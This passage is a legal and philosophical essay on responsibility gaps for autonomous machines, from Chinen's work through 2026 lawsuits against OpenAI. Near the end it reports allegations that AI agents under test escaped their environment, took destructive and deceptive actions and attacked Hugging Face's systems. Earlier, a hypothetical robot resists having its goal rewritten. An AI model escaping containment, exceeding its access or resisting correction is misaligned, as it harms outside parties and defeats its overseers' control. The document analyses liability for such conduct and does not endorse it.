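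Chinen qualifies this prediction at the end of the article, using an example from Wallach. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch in 1986, and the investigation showed how hard it is to determine who or what is to blame when a complex system fails. Several corporations had built the shuttle's parts, and a chain of officials had approved the launch. He argues that the problems of associational responsibility become pressing only if society wants to look beyond the corporations to the individual designers and engineers, and to the people who ordered the launch. In that case, autonomous machines would matter if they were independent enough to obscure the responsibility of the people around them but not enough to be blamed themselves.

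For a pedestrian who only wants compensation, this is a large concession. However, the example is not really a responsibility gap, because in a true gap no investigation, however good, would find anyone responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, discusses a similar disaster, the 1987 capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Belgium, which killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the design was poor. The chapter points out that several people were responsible, and that the difficulty lay in deciding how much each of them was to blame.

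### Does a gap have to arise, or matter?

Some accidents that look like responsibility gaps are also cases where too many parties could be responsible. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman 2019) begins with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The system determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it needed to brake, but emergency braking was off to prevent erratic driving. The safety driver had probably been watching a television show. Chesterman asks whether Uber, the driver, the software company, the car or nobody should answer for the death, and "nobody" is the least plausible answer on these facts.

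Chesterman later argued in a book that fast, opaque and autonomous systems would leave some harms without anyone to hold accountable. Zerilli (2022), in *Book Review*, disagrees, at least about civil liability. One of Chesterman's examples is a child hit by an unidentified drone. Zerilli compares it to a hit-and-run, where the law is clear but the culprit is unknown. He thinks courts can almost always find someone liable when they should, because a manufacturer need only have foreseen roughly the kind of thing that went wrong. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for keeping its front sensors away from furniture learns to drive backwards and bumps into things. Nobody planned this, but Zerilli thinks a manufacturer should expect this sort of mistake from a machine that learns.

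This is a good answer to Matthias's robot dog example. The manufacturer might not have predicted the galloping, but it could expect that a toy that changes how it moves might run into a child. The answer also works for the self-driving car that crosses the city on an errand no one gave it, if a court describes the harm broadly, as a collision with a pedestrian. If the court asks whether anyone could have foreseen the trip, the manufacturer has a better defence. Chinen's remark about foreseeability applies here, because who pays depends largely on how the court describes the harm.

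Zerilli concedes that war crimes are harder to prosecute. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command solves the problem of determining who is responsible. A chain of command helps identify who approved a weapon and who deployed it. But if every officer was careful, Schulzke's reply, like Toscano's argument, does not supply the missing mens rea.

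The Cambridge chapter challenges the idea that responsibility requires control. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car at that moment, but is responsible because they knew about the risk and chose to drive. The chapter argues that the owner of a self-driving car likewise knows that it might hit someone and accepts that risk by using it. It also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, as Sparrow did, but draws the opposite conclusion, saying that most people would blame the officer who sent the child to fight.

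The epilepsy example shows that losing control is not always an excuse, but it does not show that every owner is to blame. The driver in the example took an unusual risk, while an owner who lets a car drive itself may be taking a smaller risk than by driving it. Few people blame a driver when a sound tyre bursts without warning, although everyone knows that tyres can burst. The chapter also accepts that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. It deals with moral responsibility, not legal liability.

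Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, deny that knowing something might go wrong is enough to make a person responsible, but they too would hold the user responsible, for a different reason. They argue that society gives people the freedom to act only if they can answer for violating the rights of others. A machine can't do this, so it can act only because a user lends it their freedom. The user therefore agrees to answer for the machine before it does anything. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke expect this to indirectly encourage companies to make safer machines. In Chinen's terms, the user accepts associational responsibility in advance, and he doubts that people would do so.

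The Cambridge chapter also argues that a gap might not matter much. A programmer can correct the software without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier without naming a culprit. But someone has to pay for the correction, and a company that is never liable for its cars has less reason to look for the fault.

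## From the 2019 book to the courts and statutes of 2026

If people resist taking responsibility for what machines do, engineers can try to build machines that do less harm. Chinen devotes three of the ten chapters of *Law and Autonomous Machines* (2019) to this approach, covering law-abiding machines, moral machines, and machines as legal and moral subjects. The earlier chapters cover the same topics as the article: existing law, individual and group responsibility, and ways of rethinking both responsibility and the person who bears it. The final chapter is titled "Trigger events".

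According to the book, the difficulty of tracing harm to people gives them more reason to build more advanced systems, which then prompt calls to grant machines legal and moral status. The reasoning comes from the 2016 article, where Chinen thought safer machines would look like a better option than more responsibility by association.

### Teaching machines the law

The simplest method is to program a machine to follow existing law. In the AI and Faith interview from the second half of 2022, Chinen said that engineers have a head start with cars because traffic regulations already specify details such as speeds and lane changes. He also thought those regulations strike a rough balance between passengers and pedestrians, and that designers should start from them and let the courts interpret unclear rules.

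In the article, Chinen cites Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, who concluded that programming the law of war into a weapon would not ensure that the weapon complied with it. Weapons will become more autonomous and encounter situations their designers did not anticipate, and engineers struggle to predict how complex software will react to new information. Lin and his colleagues would therefore combine general rules with learning from particular cases. For example, a car might have a fixed rule against injuring people and learn from experience how much room to leave a child on a scooter.

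This kind of design could expose the designer to new claims. Suppose the car can avoid five people only by hitting one. A human driver would have to decide on the spot, but the designer decides long before the accident, and Chinen asks whether the designer could be responsible for that decision. He reports a survey by Peter Danielson about a robot driving a train towards five people. Only 37% of respondents agreed that the robot should switch to a track where it would kill one person, while 90% in an earlier study said a human should divert the train. A surprising number of Danielson's respondents also blamed the people on the track, which nobody did when a human was in charge.

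Danielson acknowledged problems with his method, so I would not rely much on the percentages. If the pattern is real, the pedestrian with the broken leg could have a harder time in court, because jurors might expect people to keep out of a driverless car's way.

Patrick Hew, whom Chinen also discusses, doubts that design can remove blame from people. A mousetrap catches mice without anyone's help, but nobody blames it, because people engineered its rules. Hew applies the same reasoning to foreseeable AI, even to a system ten generations removed from the one its manufacturer built. He makes an exception for neural networks that come to supply their own rules, unless people provide the weights, the numbers that determine how a network responds. Developers of current AI models choose the training data and method, but nobody picks the weights one by one, so Hew's exception might cover most of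 these models.

Chinen answers Hew with an example from Lawrence Solum, in which an AI administers thousands of trusts and can refer difficult decisions to a human trustee. If the AI makes one serious mistake after handling thousands without trouble, Chinen finds it somewhat strained to hold the human responsible. That seems right for the trustee, who may never have heard of the trust in question. It is less convincing for the firm that sells the service, since an employer doesn't escape liability for a crash because its driver had a clean record for twenty years.

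### A fine for a robot

Some writers want to build machines that respond to punishment. J. Storrs Hall imagined a robot whose only goal is to have as much money as possible, and which can pick up either a $10 bill or a $5 bill. It takes the ten. If taking the ten carries a $6 fine, the robot would keep only $4, so it takes the five. Hall also considered threatening to rewrite the robot's goal so that it prefers the $5 bill. The robot would try to avoid this because, by its present goal, it would be worse off with less money.

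The fine works only if the robot expects to pay it. With a four-in-five chance of being caught, the expected fine is $4.80, so the $10 bill is worth $5.20 on average and the robot takes it. The designer also has to program the robot to take fines into account, and could just as easily program it to leave the $10 bill alone. Fines would be more useful where nobody can write the rule in advance, but their effect would still depend on whether the designer made the robot take them into account.

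Asaro objects that Hall's scheme leaves out other purposes of punishment, including retribution, reform and deterring others. Other writers have suggested punishing a program by confining it to one part of cyberspace, deleting it without a backup, or banning its use. Deleting the car's software would mostly punish the owner, who was at home when the accident happened. Sparrow holds that punishment requires suffering, which leads Chinen to ask whether it would be ethical to build a machine that can feel something like pain.

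### Suing the car

Lawmakers could avoid these questions by making the car a legal person. Chinen told AI and Faith that ships and corporations have this status for almost purely practical reasons, so that creditors and injured people can bring claims. Chopra and White argue that a court can find a machine legally responsible for something even if the machine is not morally responsible for it. Mireille Hildebrandt adds that personhood could be fairer to the other defendants, who would otherwise have to pay the machine's share.

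The pedestrian could then sue the car, but would collect only what the car could pay. Legal scholars have suggested requiring minimum capital for each machine, keeping a register of the damage it causes, or making its principal pay. Solum suggested that a machine could buy insurance. In a footnote, Chinen doubts that such schemes settle who should bear the cost. Unless the law lets machines earn and keep money, he writes, the funds must come from some person or group. He allows that if a corporation uses the machine, its shareholders might fairly pay through smaller dividends, since they benefit from the machine.

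Chinen's doubt is a strong objection to personhood as a way of closing the responsibility gap. The money in a car's compensation fund comes from an owner or manufacturer, and a statute could require the same payment without making the car a person. Personhood could leave the pedestrian worse off if it limited the claim to whatever was in the fund.

Chinen also sees personhood as a possible first step towards rights for machines. He told AI and Faith that letting people bring claims against an AI system almost gives the system a kind of property right. He thought the moral question of whether an AI deserves concern for its own sake was still "very far in the future".

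He was more definite about users. A company that knows its AI system is flawed should check the results before it uses them to hire people or grant credit. He would start by looking for patterns across many decisions, because systematic bias may not show up in a single case and checking every case may be impractical. This duty depends on what the company knows, so a company that neglects it is personally at fault, unlike the owner in Chinen's wild-animal analogy.

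Chinen's later work is mainly about international human rights law, which he proposes as a common set of aims for governing AI. However, he says in the podcast *Mark Chinen on International Human Rights Law* (Frazier, Chinen and Patja, 2024) that this law does not bind private companies directly.

### The safety driver and the programmers

Since Chinen's book came out in 2019, prosecutors, legislators and state attorneys general have had to deal with real cases. Chinen did not make the comparisons here between those cases and his analysis.

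Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors ended their criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019 and later charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with causing the death through negligence. In November 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that both Vasquez and Uber had contributed to the crash. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo sees the case as typical of a tendency to hold users, rather than programmers or developers, responsible for self-driving cars.

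The charge fits Chinen's view that criminal law looks for someone personally at fault, since Vasquez's job was to watch the road. But the case also shows that blame may fall on the nearest person when several others contributed, a problem the term "responsibility gap" can hide. Bo describes automation bias, in which people rely too much on a system and stop paying attention. If a badly designed dashboard made this worse, Bo thinks the driver might not be criminally responsible.

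A manufacturer could also shift responsibility by returning control to the driver just before a crash. The AI and Faith interviewer told Chinen that, according to a federal report, Tesla's Autopilot switched off when a collision was imminent, and asked him about it. Chinen thought Tesla was right to let a human take over, but said this was not foolproof and it might be better to stop humans from intervening, since they are the source of error. He did not say who should be liable if the human had no time to react. In court, the time the human had to react should matter more than whether the human was officially in control.

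Whether a programmer could be guilty depends mostly on causation. Bo asks whether the programmer could have understood and foreseen the risk, and whether dealing with it was part of the programmer's job. If the car hits the pedestrian because of a badly designed algorithm, the programmer might be criminally responsible. If somebody else mislabelled the training images, the programmer arguably could not have foreseen the mistake. If the car learned the behaviour from data it collected on the road, a court would have to ask whether the programmer could have foreseen that risk. If the pedestrian unforeseeably slipped and fell in front of the car, the fall breaks the causal link.

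Bo also thinks the dashboard is arguably not the programmer's responsibility, which illustrates Chinen's gap. A bad dashboard might excuse the driver, while the programmer could say that someone else designed it. A prosecutor would then have to find the designer and show that the designer's mistake was serious enough to be a crime. The case supports Chinen's prediction much better for criminal law than for civil claims, because the pedestrian can sue the manufacturer without identifying any individual within it.

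### California removes an excuse

California addressed civil claims in AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a claimant may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, mentions cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

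The statute defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which is close to Chinen's view of autonomy as a range. Defendants can't use one of his two parameters, the machine's autonomy, as a defence, however high it is. The other, the link between the defendant and the harm, still matters because defendants may present evidence about causation and foreseeability. If the self-driving car crosses the city without being told to, the manufacturer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the trip, but not that the car decided to go.

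California has barred one defense without making anyone strictly liable, and the pedestrian still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim. The state has not clearly taken either course Chinen expected, which were to expand responsibility by association or to let the people involved escape it. The law will matter most if defendants would otherwise have persuaded juries that "the AI did it". It does little about the unforeseeable accidents that worried Matthias.

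### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 placeholders for defendants the state can name later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. The state's claims rest on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers conduct endangering the public at large. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

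This is much closer than any car accident to the self-directed machine that Chinen found hard to imagine in 2016. The agents left the closed test environment they were supposed to stay inside. But it is not clear that they acted on their own, because the state says OpenAI's models often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their assigned tasks. Similarly, an employee who breaks into another firm's office to finish a job for the boss is not clearly on a frolic, meaning outside the scope of employment.

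California's case against OpenAI rests on the company's own conduct, not merely on its ownership of the agents. The state says OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, left out safeguards during testing, used a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. On this account, the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Chinen would recognise both the preference for personal fault over association and the treatment of a large organisation as a single wrongdoer. The suit fits less well with his expectation that fault becomes harder to find as machines become more autonomous, because the machines' known tendency to act on their own is part of the case against the company.

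The argument depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but the state only needs to persuade the court that some kind of escape was likely. According to Boone, OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it could weaken OpenAI's defense on foreseeability, because a company can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee a problem its whole industry knows about. California would still have to prove its allegations.

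If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing in its defense that its agents had acted autonomously. Hugging Face would still have to show why OpenAI was liable.

Florida has gone further towards individual liability. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm allegedly connected with ChatGPT. The claims include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable, according to Entrepreneur's *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks*. The Attorney General alleges that Altman and the company put speed and profit ahead of safety and ignored repeated warnings from experts.

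Florida's case against Altman moves from the company to the individual, a step Chinen thought would make responsibility by association a pressing problem. Florida avoids much of that problem by accusing Altman of making bad decisions himself. A chief executive is also easier to connect to the decision to release a product than one of several hundred engineers would be. A court that made Altman pay only because he ran the company would depart more clearly from the attitudes Chinen describes.

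According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses the models. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Punishing only people who knew of a danger and ignored it would fit easily with existing criminal law. But if the law could also send a careful engineer to prison for what an agent did, it would impose the kind of responsibility by association that Chinen expects people to reject.
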